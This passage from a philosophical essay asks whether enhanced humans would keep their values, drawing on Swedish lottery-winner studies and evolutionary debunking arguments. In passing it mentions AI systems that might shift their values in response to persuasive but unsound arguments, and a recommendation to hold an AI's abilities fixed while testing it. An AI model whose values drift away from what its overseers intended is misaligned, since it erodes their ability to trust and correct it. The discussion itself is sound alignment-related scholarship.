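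Another argument for stability doesn't depend on lotteries. Turner asked the critic to imagine pills that could change his values in any way he liked, then asked whether he would be expected to choose one that left him with almost completely different values. He probably wouldn't. A father who loves his children doesn't want to take a pill that would make him indifferent to them, because he can foresee what would happen to them. A more intelligent father should be better at recognizing and avoiding such pills.

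This argument covers only the changes people see coming. Few people choose to become callous in one step, but a person may gradually get used to others doing what she wants. Greater intelligence might help her notice the change, or it might help her find better reasons to think nothing is wrong.

### When the stakes grow

The pattern in the Swedish tax results can also be a reason to doubt that the finding carries over. If people change their minds where their own interests are at stake, they should change more when they have more at stake. Lottery winners have a direct financial interest in only a few policies, while an enhanced person might have a stake in almost everything, including who else may become enhanced, who owns her inventions and whether people with ordinary abilities can outvote her.

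The prizes in the lottery studies are too small to show how far such shifts would go. A restored wealth tax would cost a winner of $100,000 at most $803 a year, and winners' opposition to it rose by 0.057 SD. If the effect grew in proportion to the stake, a stake 100 times as large would move opinion by almost 6 SD. That is more than a five-point answer scale allows, so the effect must level off somewhere.

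The Swedish winners did not come to believe more strongly that success follows hard work, so their self-serving thinking had a limit. Winning seems to have affected what they wanted from the government more than how they saw the world, at least for prizes of the sizes in the survey.

An enhanced person might at first shift her opinions further without any change in her values. She could conclude that ordinary voters make bad decisions about subjects they can't understand, and she might be right. But if she acted on that view for 50 years and brought up her children to share it, it would be hard to still call it an opinion about a particular policy. By then she might well believe that some people are entitled to rule others, which is a value.

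### Whether values ought to stay the same

The argument so far has treated a change in values as a failure, but many philosophers think better reasoning should sometimes lead people to change their values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines one family of arguments for such changes.

In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who discovers she took the pill has not learned that her belief is false, but she has lost her justification for it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Natural selection shaped many human values because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not those values were correct.

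Some evolutionary arguments against our values apply only to particular ones. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for selfishness but not the case for caring about everyone equally. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against favoring our own species, and Isaac Wiegman makes one against retribution. Other philosophers apply this reasoning to all of morality.

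If any of these arguments is sound, an enhanced person who understood it and kept all her old values would have failed to learn something. Lottery winners aren't a test of this, because a prize gives them no new argument. It may still be good news that their moral views stayed stable, since they had no good reason to change them. Ideally, people's values would resist money and flattery but respond to sound arguments, and researchers have tested only the first of these.

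Dale and Saad say it is extremely controversial whether debunking arguments work. Some critics object that the same reasoning would undermine many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad also point out that an unsound argument can still be influential. They are discussing AI systems, which might change their values in response to a debunking argument whether or not it was correct, but a person who could follow more arguments could also fall for more bad ones.

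Many apparent improvements in people's values are changes in their beliefs. A man may stop fishing when he learns that fish feel pain, because he never wanted to cause pain for fun. Better reasoning and more knowledge would lead to many changes like this, even if people's values stayed completely stable. Some philosophers think facts alone can never give a rational person a reason to change what she values for its own sake. Others think she could discover that her deepest values were mistaken.

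Stable values are not reassuring if they are bad. As Dale and Saad note, humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, and enhancing a cruel person without changing his values would be a disaster. If people two centuries ago had been able to make their values permanent, many would have locked in their approval of slavery.

In practice, other people might be unable to tell whether someone's values had improved or been corrupted. If an enhanced person announced that property rights no longer mattered, and gave an argument nobody else could follow, her neighbors would have to decide whether to trust her. One clue would be whether the conclusion suited her. A person who decides she owes more to others deserves less suspicion than one who decides she may take what she wants. This test isn't reliable, though, because people have also done great harm in causes that brought them no personal benefit.

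### What would strengthen or weaken the inference

Evidence from much larger windfalls would help most in judging whether the finding holds at greater scale. If jackpot winners answered the moral questions in the same way as matched controls, values would seem to hold over a much wider range of wealth. If their answers instead diverged gradually as prizes grew, that would suggest that having more options slowly changes people. A sudden jump among the very richest would suggest that what matters is no longer needing anyone else.

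Researchers could also check existing data for a small minority of winners who change drastically. If there is one, the answers of large winners should be more spread out than those of matched controls, even if the averages are the same. An equal spread would strengthen the inference. The 662 people in the survey who won more than $100,000 may be too few to reveal such a minority, so adding other lotteries would make the comparison more convincing.

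None of this would address the difference between having more money and having a different mind. Researchers would need to study people whose reasoning had changed. If a drug or treatment ever raised intelligence substantially in a randomized trial, the researchers should ask participants moral questions before and after, as well as testing their memory. Large changes in participants' values would seriously weaken the inference from lottery winners. Stable answers would support it far better than any lottery study could, though the participants would still be living among people who could hold them to account.

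Gains in power are a little easier to study than gains in intelligence. Candidates who barely win an election resemble candidates who barely lose, but afterwards only the winners hold office. Asking both groups about right and wrong several years later would show whether holding power changes people's answers, although most elected officials are still constrained by courts, newspapers and another election.

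If enhancement became possible, the safest way to learn about its effects would be to adapt Carlsmith's recommendation that developers keep an AI system's abilities fixed while they test it, and only then give it more freedom to act. Applied to people, this would mean raising a volunteer's abilities slightly while she kept her ordinary job and had no new authority. Before each step, she would record what she valued and which future changes of mind she would regard as mistakes. The people deciding whether to continue could then compare her later values with this record, a baseline the Swedish researchers never had for their winners.
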